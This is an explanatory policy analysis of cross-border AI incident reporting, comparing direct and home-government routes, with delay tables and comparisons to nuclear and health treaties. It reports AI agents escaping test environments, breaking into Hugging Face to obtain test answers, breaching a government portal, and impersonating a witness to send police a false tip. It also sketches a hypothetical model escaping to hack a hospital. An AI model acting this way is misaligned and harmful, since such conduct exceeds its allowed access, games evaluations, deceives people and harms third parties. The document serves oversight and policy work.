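# Should AI firms report incidents directly to an international body or through their home governments?

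## The two routes and who takes part in them

AI incident reporting means telling an outside authority, usually a government, that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, defines an incident report as a formal notice to a designated government body or authority. But harm from AI can cross borders, and a government that learns of an incident from a company may not tell the other governments affected.

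An alerting body would be an international organisation that receives incident reports and warns states. No worldwide one exists yet for AI, so part of the question is how to design it. A firm's report could reach the body by two routes. On the direct route, the firm sends its report to the body without needing its government's clearance first. On the home-government route, the firm reports to its home state (the state whose law governs it), which decides whether and when to notify the body.

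### One incident, three states

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) records a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. It describes how an incident in one country can come from a model developed in a second and running on machines in a third. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that training needs many tightly connected machines and is hard to move, while a finished model works best close to its users. Developers therefore have good reason to run models abroad.

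In a hypothetical case, a developer headquartered in state A has trained a new model and is testing it before launch on computers rented from a cloud provider in state B. During a hacking exercise in a closed test environment, the model finds a way out to the internet, breaks into the records of a hospital group in state C and copies some files. The hospital group has not noticed the break-in.

The developer is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and its home state is A. The cloud provider, a company that rents out computers for training or running models, has B as its home state, so the two firms answer to different governments. C is the affected state. If the hospital's defences had held, the event would have been a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents,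 though it notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

The story draws on a real incident. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the answers to their test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the order of events. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed which models were involved, what kind of test it was, and which safeguards its researchers had switched off.

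### What the developer and the cloud provider can see

The developer in A has logs of the model's steps and knows which model was running, what instructions it had and how it had behaved in earlier tests. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed the facts that outsiders still lacked, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the task had given the agents, how long detection took and whether any harm was continuing. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have supplied these facts.

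Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They argue that, for most types of incident, almost no one but the developer can see the danger early, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report it. Developers, in turn, may not see an incident's effects. The developer's logs may show that the model copied hospital files, but not whether a ward lost access to its records the next morning. A rule that requires a report only after confirmed harm therefore depends on a fact that the developer often cannot check.

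A cloud provider sees the event from outside, but it knows who pays the bill. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, providers already record each customer's hardware, hours of chip time, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Such records can indicate what the chips are being used for. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, at least when the customer was not trying to hide it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured only the electricity flowing into a single chip and distinguished between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

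None of this would show the provider in B what the model did that night. Cloud providers do not normally read their customers' code or data, and Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that a US law compelling access to customers' encrypted data through their cloud providers would raise serious constitutional concerns. The provider would see a customer's machines opening connections to unfamiliar addresses in C and might reasonably conclude that a criminal had hijacked the account. Its records are more useful for checking the developer's report of the incident than for replacing it. Some developers own their data centres, and in those cases one firm holds both sets of evidence, so this check is not possible.

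Providers can also know less about their customers than their billing records suggest. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used advanced Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. This became public only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

Some incidents are invisible to both firms. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe state-run influence campaigns that intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered but that left no signal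 in any developer's systems. An alerting body that relied only on firms' reports would miss these cases, whichever route the firms used.

### Following the report

Both routes begin with the developer's own staff. An engineer in A spots the strange connections in the logs, the security team confirms them, and lawyers and executives discuss whom to tell. If they decide to tell nobody, the choice of route makes no difference. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts.

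| Step | Who knows | Who decides what happens next | Who can stop the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes: staff find the break-in | A few employees | The developer's executives and lawyers | The same executives |
| Home-government route: an agency in A receives the report | The developer and the agency | Agency officials | The agency, by filing it away |
| Home-government route: A considers telling the alerting body | Several offices in A | Senior officials or ministers | Any office with a veto |
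| Home-government route: the alerting body receives A's notice | The developer, A and the alerting body | The body's staff | The body, if it finds the notice too thin |
| Direct route: the alerting body receives the developer's report | The developer and the alerting body, plus A if the developer copies it in | The body's staff | The body, or A if its law lets it intervene |
| Direct route: the alerting body asks A about the report | The developer, the alerting body and A | The body's staff | The body, or A if a warning needs its agreement |
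| Both routes: C receives a warning | Everyone above, and C | C's own authorities | Nobody |

The direct route removes two points at which A could hold the report back, but A may still have a veto. If the alerting body's rules forbid a warning until A has confirmed the facts, A can block the warning by withholding confirmation. Even then, the body knows about the break-in and can ask A about it. On the home-government route, A can stay silent, and the body has no way of knowing that the break-in happened.

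A serious argument for the home-government route is that a government can act, whereas an alerting body could not normally order a developer in A to shut down a model. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have firms notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also builds its cross-border system on national or regional authorities, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which would coordinate the response and work with each other through mutual-recognition agreements and a common reporting format.

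The danger is that the first office to receive the report doesn't pass it on. Arnold and Llerena worry about this within the United States, where a report can sit with a state agency that has little authority to act on it. The hospital in C is even further away, and no official in A represents it.

The cloud provider may report to B, so two governments would each hold part of the story, and each may assume that the other will pass it on. C may also find out for itself, as Hugging Face did. C's law might then require the hospital to report the attack. India, for example, requires notice to its computer emergency response team within six hours, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that this duty now covers AI-assisted exploitation. C could then alert the international body before A did, though it would probably not know which model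 had carried out the attack.

### Alerts, full reports and routine reports

Three different documents go by the name of "report", and the case for sending them directly is much stronger for some than for others.

An urgent alert is short. In the invented case, it would give the time of the break-in, the addresses the model reached, the weakness it used, whether it is still active and a telephone number. Its purpose is to let C close the hole. A full report comes later and explains causes, damage and repairs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the deadlines for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI: a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. A routine transparency report is due on a regular schedule, not in response to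 an incident, and covers topics such as a developer's testing practices or its internal use of unreleased models.

Delay harms alerts the most. If the hospital's systems are still open, something else can get in while the alert sits in a ministry's inbox for a day. An alert also contains little that a company would mind sharing. However, a description of an unrepaired software flaw is dangerous in the wrong hands, so A's security services may object to its release.

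A week's delay matters much less for a full report. Its contents are more sensitive, and someone with legal powers may have to demand the missing parts. These are reasons to choose the home government, at least as the first recipient. A routine report hardly needs a fast private channel, because the firm can publish most of it.

Keeping the three apart also answers a common complaint about deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum warns that firms will file premature and unreliable reports if deadlines are set as though they had already found the root cause. This is a good objection to demanding a full report within 24 hours, but it has less force against an alert in which the firm can say the cause is unknown. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar division for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with containment, with the firm sending a simple notice first and the details once the event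 is over.

They also think many events, including the Hugging Face breach, could allow a more relaxed timetable. That seems fair when the victim has already found the intruder, but the hospital in C has not found its intruder.

Not every incident warrants an international alert. Gomez and colleagues sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that need only shared information or support, and those that need no international response. Their framework puts a loss of developer control in the first group even before anyone has confirmed harm, so the break-in in C would belong there. A near miss that exposes a weakness relevant to other developers or countries would call for shared information.

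### May, must and forbid

Arguments about direct reporting often run together three separate questions.

Whether a firm may report directly depends largely on the alerting body, whose rules must allow it to accept a message from a company and act on it. A public email address is not enough if the staff may act only on notices from states.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting, which regulations require, from voluntary reporting, which they permit and encourage. The same incident can be subject to mandatory reporting in one jurisdiction but not in another. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under EU law, while California officials said that it fell below their state's mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.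 A reporting duty must also specify who receives the report. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and began designing a process for telling federal officials. A duty to tell the home government does not settle whether the firm may also tell anyone abroad.

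The home state might try to block a developer from reporting directly to the international body by invoking official secrecy, export controls or a criminal investigation. These powers can matter even if the state rarely uses them. If the law is unclear, the developer's lawyers will advise asking the government first, and a firm that waits for the answer is in effect reporting through its home government, even if the international body's rules allow direct reports.

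The direct route, which can be voluntary, therefore needs a "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the third, at least for the kind of report being considered. Proposals often leave these points open. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for common standards on rapid incident reporting but, as *AI事故誰通報？* (林, 2026) pointed out, named no international body to receive the reports.

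### Four tests for a route

Speed is the time between the developer's discovery and a usable warning in C. It should include any delay after the alerting body receives the report, because a report that arrives within an hour does not help the hospital if the body then waits two weeks for permission to issue a warning.

Completeness depends on how many serious incidents and near misses are reported to the international body, and how much of what the firm knows about them is included. Current arrangements seem weak on completeness. GovAI notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

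Reliability is the chance that a warning is true and accurate enough to act on. Firms and governments can both be mistaken, and both can slant the facts in their own favour. Confirming a report makes it more reliable but delays the warning, and states will soon ignore a body that spreads false alarms.

The last test is acceptability to states, meaning whether governments will join the arrangement, let their firms take part and act on the warnings. Some governments' opinions matter more than others'. C has good reason to welcome direct reports, but the developer and its logs are in A. If A stays out and forbids its firms to take part, the alerting body loses the best evidence about what the model did.

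## How AI firms' incident reports travel now

In December 2026, an AI developer could report an incident to several recipients, but none was a worldwide alerting body. The European Union and California had reporting requirements in force. The US government was still designing its own process, the US and China had agreed to warn each other, and Singapore had suggested a pilot open to any country.

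| Channel | Status in December 2026 | Who sends | Who receives | Does another state learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Possibly, if the EU shares the report |
| US state laws | California's in force, New York's and Illinois's from 2027 | Frontier developers | State authorities | Unlikely |
| US federal process | Voluntary guidance published, reporting process in design | Developers | Federal officials | Only if Washington tells it |
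| US-China channel | Agreed, with its workings still unclear | The US and Chinese governments | Each other | The other power does, but third countries do not |
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed | AI users, probably through their governments | Participating countries | Yes, if it takes part |

### The European Union's AI Office

The EU has the strongest of these channels. Fischer and Presta explain that the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them directly to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act also calls for reports to national authorities "as appropriate", but a developer in California doesn't need clearance from any government to report to the AI Office.

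Firms have room to argue about what counts as serious. The Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. In the invented case of the hospital group in state C, a model copied some patient records, but nobody was hurt and no ward closed. One lawyer might say that the copying infringed the patients' right to privacy, and another that the harm was too slight. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

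If C is outside the EU, its government depends on what Brussels chooses to share. Arnold and Llerena cite Article 78(5) of the Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and they want the US to sign one. This helps only countries that have an agreement in place before the incident. The AI Office could presumably still send other countries a warning with the confidential parts removed. That might be enough for the hospital, which needs to know which vulnerability to fix, not how the developer trained its model.

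Other developers may not hear much either, because the EU rules do not require firms to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry, as GovAI notes. The rules also do not require an independent investigation.

### The American states

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, give developers 72 hours.

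All three laws define the term the same way, and Arnold and Llerena think the definition is much too narrow. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging up to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in in C would be unlikely to qualify, since one set of stolen hospital files is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta say no AI breakout had clearly met the standard as of 30 November 2026.

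A report that qualifies has to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Some state laws also restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their own internal use of AI. Officials who can't share this information with the federal government are unlikely to share it with a foreign one. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing because these assessments are among the most likely sources of information about threats to national security.

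### Washington's new process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so the federal process relies on a White House demand and voluntary guidance. In October 2026, after Anthropic's visa-application case, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force called for immediate disclosure and told developers to move quickly to remedy any harm. (The Trump administration says "super intelligence", or SI, where most people say "artificial intelligence".)

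According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design the reporting process. The process will cover breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, Hoefer adds, three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents: the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency.

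Their guidance sets a far lower threshold than the state laws. A "control incident" occurs when an agent, on its own initiative, takes a significant action that breaches its operator's restrictions, even if no one outside the company is affected. The invented model would have caused a control incident as soon as it got out to the internet, before it touched the hospital's records. The guidance also covers near misses, and gives companies channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. The definition of a control incident excludes events caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who plants malicious instructions in text that the model reads. The task force is looking at those cases separately.

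After an incident, the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. Hoefer warns that a candid record of this sort would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to people trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to firms that report early and frankly.

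It is hard to tell how much of this information would leave the US. The visa case doesn't show how much the US would share with other countries, because the US government was both the home government and the affected party. Under a process designed in the Department of War, officials may well treat incident reports as national-security information, which would make the reports harder to share with C.

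### The line between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up such a channel during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

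The two governments then published almost identical statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council of "AI incidents". This may only reflect the White House's preferred vocabulary. The threshold for an alert is a bigger problem. In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, but in a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of serious incidents. A break-in at a hospital could easily be serious without affecting national security.

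Bessent wanted either side to be able to use the channel to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. A week after the speech, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)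 presented this as an agreement, although Trump described a shared opinion.

There was no public sign that the incident channel had opened. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks due that month, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had announced in September. The presidents' next chance to settle the details was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they expected to meet (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

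If the channel does open, it will be a version of the home-government route. An American developer would tell the US government, which would decide whether to tell the Chinese government. A warning might reach a hospital in Shanghai this way, but the channel would not carry it to third countries, so a hospital in Nairobi would not get it.

The main purpose, however, may be to keep the two governments from misreading an incident, rather than to protect victims. Bessent said that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing could mistake the breach for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong might calm them, even if it came too late to save the hospital's files.

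George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the mechanism sets a precedent that other countries may follow. If they set up channels in pairs, twenty countries would need 190 channels for every government to be able to warn every other directly.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed something closer to a shared system on 28 October 2026, at a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission hosted by Norway and Finland. He argued that the world learns about frontier models' safety from the companies that build them, although governments and businesses also encounter failures when they use the models.

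EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) summarises Wong's remarks, which his office published. The pilot would cover serious failures that governments, businesses and other users encounter, including near misses and events outside existing reporting rules. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to record, then test secure ways to gather and exchange reports before deciding whether a wider arrangement could work.

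Under the international AI incident-reporting pilot that Prime Minister Wong proposed, a company would probably report to its government, which would then inform the other participants. Wong wanted to explore how "participating countries can collect and exchange this information securely", as quoted in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), and he did not describe a direct channel for developers. He invited interested parties as well as countries to help launch the pilot, so companies might get a larger role later.

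The new part of the proposal is that a user can make the first report. In the invented case, the hospital group could tell C, and C could tell A and B if they had joined, without anyone waiting for the developer to admit what happened. But the hospital group has not noticed the break-in, and if it does, it may see only an intruder using a stolen password. User reports should work better for products that people knowingly use, such as a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, than for intrusions by a model the victim has never heard of.

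Governments will probably find the pilot easy to accept, because taking part would be voluntary and Wong said that exchanges should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. But these terms would also let a government withhold the most alarming incidents.

Norway and Finland promised talks among experts from interested countries, but they gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead. The pilot has some political support. In September, Singapore, 21 other countries and the European Commission had signed a declaration in which they urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and asked UN members to consider an international institution.

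### How long the reports took in 2026

The year's best-known cases show where the time went.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | The public on 16 July (from Hugging Face) and 21 July (from OpenAI), and the AI Office by 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | Probably August | The Australian government in September |
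| An Anthropic model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip | July | Late September | The police in early October |

The Hugging Face breach went furthest through official channels. OpenAI had reported it to EU authorities by 18 September, when GovAI published its brief. California officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold. OpenAI also published a technical report and let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. Even so, by mid-October the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

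Fischer and Presta are less sure than Herbosch that OpenAI had to tell the AI Office, because the breach arguably caused none of the four kinds of harm in the Act's definition. OpenAI may have told the office just out of caution. Once Hugging Face had made the attack public, saying nothing would have been risky for OpenAI and would have concealed very little.

OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. The breach took place in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

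OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Using a public inbox was a separate failure. OpenAI could surely have found a better address in Canberra, but no company will know the right official in every country its agents might reach. An alerting body could help just by keeping an up-to-date list of contacts.

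The Philadelphia case differs in that detection took up most of the delay. An Anthropic model sent the city's police a false homicide tip in July, and the police later criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. On the dates that Hoefer gives, Anthropic took at least seven weeks to find out about the tip and then less than three weeks to tell the police. A better reporting route could have shortened only the second period.

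Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta say that Google waited nearly two months to disclose the hacks, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

In the Australian and Philadelphia cases, the company itself caused the delay, so bypassing the home government would have saved no time. This weakens the argument that direct reporting would be much faster. But the two cases don't show that governments pass reports on promptly. They hardly test the home-government route, because Washington had no dedicated process for receiving such reports when the incidents happened.

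OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote directly to the victim, which is neither of the two routes. For an urgent alert this is often the best choice, because the victim has to fix the weakness. It works less well when the developer does not know who the victims are, or when the same weakness exists in thousands of organisations across many countries. An alerting body would be most useful in those cases.

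Firms can also publish their reports, which reaches every state at once without anyone's permission. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, according to AsiaOne. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Other developers can still learn from cases that old, but the reports come too late to be much use as warnings.

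### Why OpenAI reported to Brussels

OpenAI's report to the EU's AI Office is the closest thing so far to direct reporting at the international level. A US firm told a supranational regulator about an attack by its own agents, and it did not have to send the report through the US government. The main victim, Hugging Face, is also American, with its headquarters in New York.

But OpenAI was dealing with the regulator of a large market. The AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, and the Commission can fine those that break the rules. A developer could avoid the Act by leaving the EU market, but it would lose access to some 450 million people. A worldwide alerting body could not bar a company from a market, and it could not fine anyone unless states gave it that power. Most countries could not copy the EU's approach on their own either, because a developer might find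 it cheaper to withdraw its product from a small market than to comply.

If OpenAI's report lacks detail, the AI Office could reject it as insufficient and open an investigation. An alerting body without legal powers could ask OpenAI for more, but might then have to choose between issuing a vague warning and issuing none.

The EU could in principle forward the reports it receives to the alerting body. Firms would file once, and the alerting body would get reports from companies that had a legal duty to send them. However, Article 78(5), as Arnold and Llerena describe it, covers sharing confidential information with other countries, and an international organisation is not a country. The Commission would probably need another legal basis or have to remove the confidential parts first. The alerting body would also have to wait for an intermediary again, this time the EU.

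## The route through a home government and how long it takes

On the home-government route, the developer reports the break-in at the hospital group in C to an agency in A, perhaps a cybersecurity centre or an AI safety institute. The agency checks what it can and consults other parts of the government, such as the foreign ministry, the intelligence services and the department responsible for the technology industry. Someone senior enough then approves a notice, and an official sends it to the alerting body. Meanwhile, the weakness in the hospital group's systems may remain open.

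Nobody has measured how long it takes to report an AI incident through a home government, because there is no worldwide body to alert. But governments have been warning each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks for decades. The nuclear treaty places the duty to notify on states alone, and a survey of the officials who notify the World Health Organization (WHO) gives some idea of how long notification takes.

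### A notification duty for states alone

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It entered into force a month later, according to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which receives the notices. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reports 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

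The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires governments to report accidents and puts no duty on the companies that run reactors. Article 1 covers accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so a government must also report accidents at private plants. How the government finds out about them is a matter for its own law.

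The government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, every state that the accident affects or may affect. This first notice needs to give only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The IAEA must then inform the other parties, its own members and any other state at risk. The government must "promptly" send any further details it has, such as the likely cause and the expected course of the release. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let A send C a short alert while the developer was still looking for the root cause.

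The treaty sets no number of hours for "forthwith" or "promptly", so a government that spent a day consulting its ministries could argue that it had acted forthwith. A state that felt wronged could eventually go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but parties may opt out of both when they join, and the treaty sets no penalty for late notice.

The notifying state is also the first to judge whether the duty applies. It must report an accident if an actual or likely radioactive release could matter for radiological safety in another country, and may choose whether to report lesser accidents. This threshold doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt, whereas most of the definition of a reportable AI incident in the American state laws does. Under a similar rule for AI, A would have to notify as soon as the model's escape might affect C, even if nobody yet knew whether a ward had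 lost its records.

Article 7 requires each state to name a contact point that is available at all times, and requires the IAEA to keep the list up to date. With a list like that, the US government could have phoned a staffed office in Canberra about the Medicare breach.

A rule that requires only states to report suits reactors better than AI models, because fallout can reveal an accident that a government has not reported. Monitors in Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident. By contrast, the hospital in C might see at most connections from rented computers in B, with nothing to link them to a developer in A. The treaty also gives the IAEA no procedure for acting on a report from a plant's operator. If an AI treaty also lacked such a procedure, the international body would often take no action on an incident that A did not report.

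### What disease-reporting officials told researchers

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a public health emergency of international concern. The notice goes through the national focal point, the office in each state that sends and receives official messages under the Regulations.

*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) invited all 196 offices to answer an online questionnaire in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19 emerged. Of these, 121 (62%) responded, 105 in full and 16 in part.

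Over 35% of the offices said that officials in other ministries had to clear a notification before it went to WHO. The true share may be higher, since another 15% had never reported an event and did not say whether they would need clearance. After deciding that an event was notifiable, 69% usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours, while 28% usually took 48 to 72 hours. The offices that took more than 48 hours by their own account usually missed the 24-hour deadline. It is unclear how many of the others met it, because the published results have no separate category for notices sent within 24 hours.

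Packer and colleagues also asked what affected timely notification.

| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Possible damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
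| Possible damage to tourism or trade | 33% |

Two in five offices cited a lack of authority to notify WHO, even though notifying WHO is their job. More of them worried about what would happen to the information once WHO had it. A direct route wouldn't remove that worry, because a developer would have as much reason as a ministry to wonder what an alerting body would do with its report.

The figure on clearance is probably close to the truth for the offices that replied, because officials know whether they need a signature from another ministry. The times are weaker evidence, because officials who were expected to be quick were estimating their own usual speed in a study commissioned by WHO. Although the survey was anonymous, Packer and colleagues warn that respondents may have given the answers they thought they should, and that the offices that did not reply may differ from those that did.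 An office too overstretched to fill in a questionnaire is unlikely to be faster at reporting outbreaks. Answers about what "usually" happens also leave out the rare events that a government would most like to hide.

The clock also starts late, once the office has decided that the event is notifiable. It leaves out the days in which doctors notice an unusual illness, a laboratory identifies it and local officials pass the news upwards. It may also leave out some of the clearance, because ministries can argue about whether an event is notifiable before anyone decides. In the hospital case, the clock would start only after A's agency had read the developer's report, checked it and concluded that it should be sent abroad.

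### Why clearance is slow

*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) describes what clearance involves, using 25 interviews as well as the survey. Some ministries check the information and documents for errors, and other departments consider how the notice might harm the country. Many of the officials who must approve it are unfamiliar with the Regulations. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence of intentional non-compliance, although an official who knew of a cover-up would be unlikely to mention it in a study for WHO.

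Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, argue that it can be rational for governments to withhold information because of the risks of sharing it. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS outbreak of 2003, and Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by more than 60% after the H1N1 flu outbreak of 2009. Sometimes bureaucracy alone delays a report. During SARS, news of the disease reportedly took three extra days to reach the provincial authorities because nobody with permission to open a "top secret" report was present.

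A would have similar worries about the hospital break-in. If it tells the world that its leading developer lost control of a model, other countries may suspend the developer's products and victims may sue. A's own hospitals are working normally, so it also has less to gain from reporting than a country with an epidemic, which may need foreign help and can't hide its sick for long.

### Adding up the delay

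The time between an incident and a notice at the alerting body is a sum of four parts:

total delay = detection + the firm's decision + state clearance + transmission

When a firm reports through its home government, the delay has four stages. Detection lasts from the incident until the firm discovers it, and the firm's decision lasts from then until it sends the report. State clearance lasts from when the government receives the report until it approves a notice. Transmission is the time it takes for the message to be delivered and read. Reporting directly removes state clearance and leaves the other three stages unchanged.

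The calculation below is an illustration. It assumes that state clearance takes two days, the upper end of the survey's most common answer, and that a staffed alerting body reads a message within an hour. The fast developer is hypothetical, and the slow one follows the timeline of the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered after 54 days and reported after another 30, according to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026).

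| Part of the delay | Slow developer | Fast developer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 54 days | 6 hours |
| The firm's decision | 30 days | 12 hours |
| State clearance | 2 days | 48 hours |
| Transmission | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total on the home-government route | About 86 days | 67 hours |
| Total on the direct route | About 84 days | 19 hours |
| Share of the delay that the direct route removes | 2% | 72% |

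For the slow developer, the choice of route hardly affects speed. Requiring it to report within a day of discovery would save 29 days, more than fourteen times as much as bypassing the government. For the fast developer, state clearance causes most of the delay, and a direct report reaches the alerting body in less than a day instead of nearly three.

The known AI incidents of 2026 look much more like the slow column. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The false homicide tip in Philadelphia also took a long time to detect. The police had little chance of spotting it sooner because the model had posed as someone with information about the case (Viviani, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

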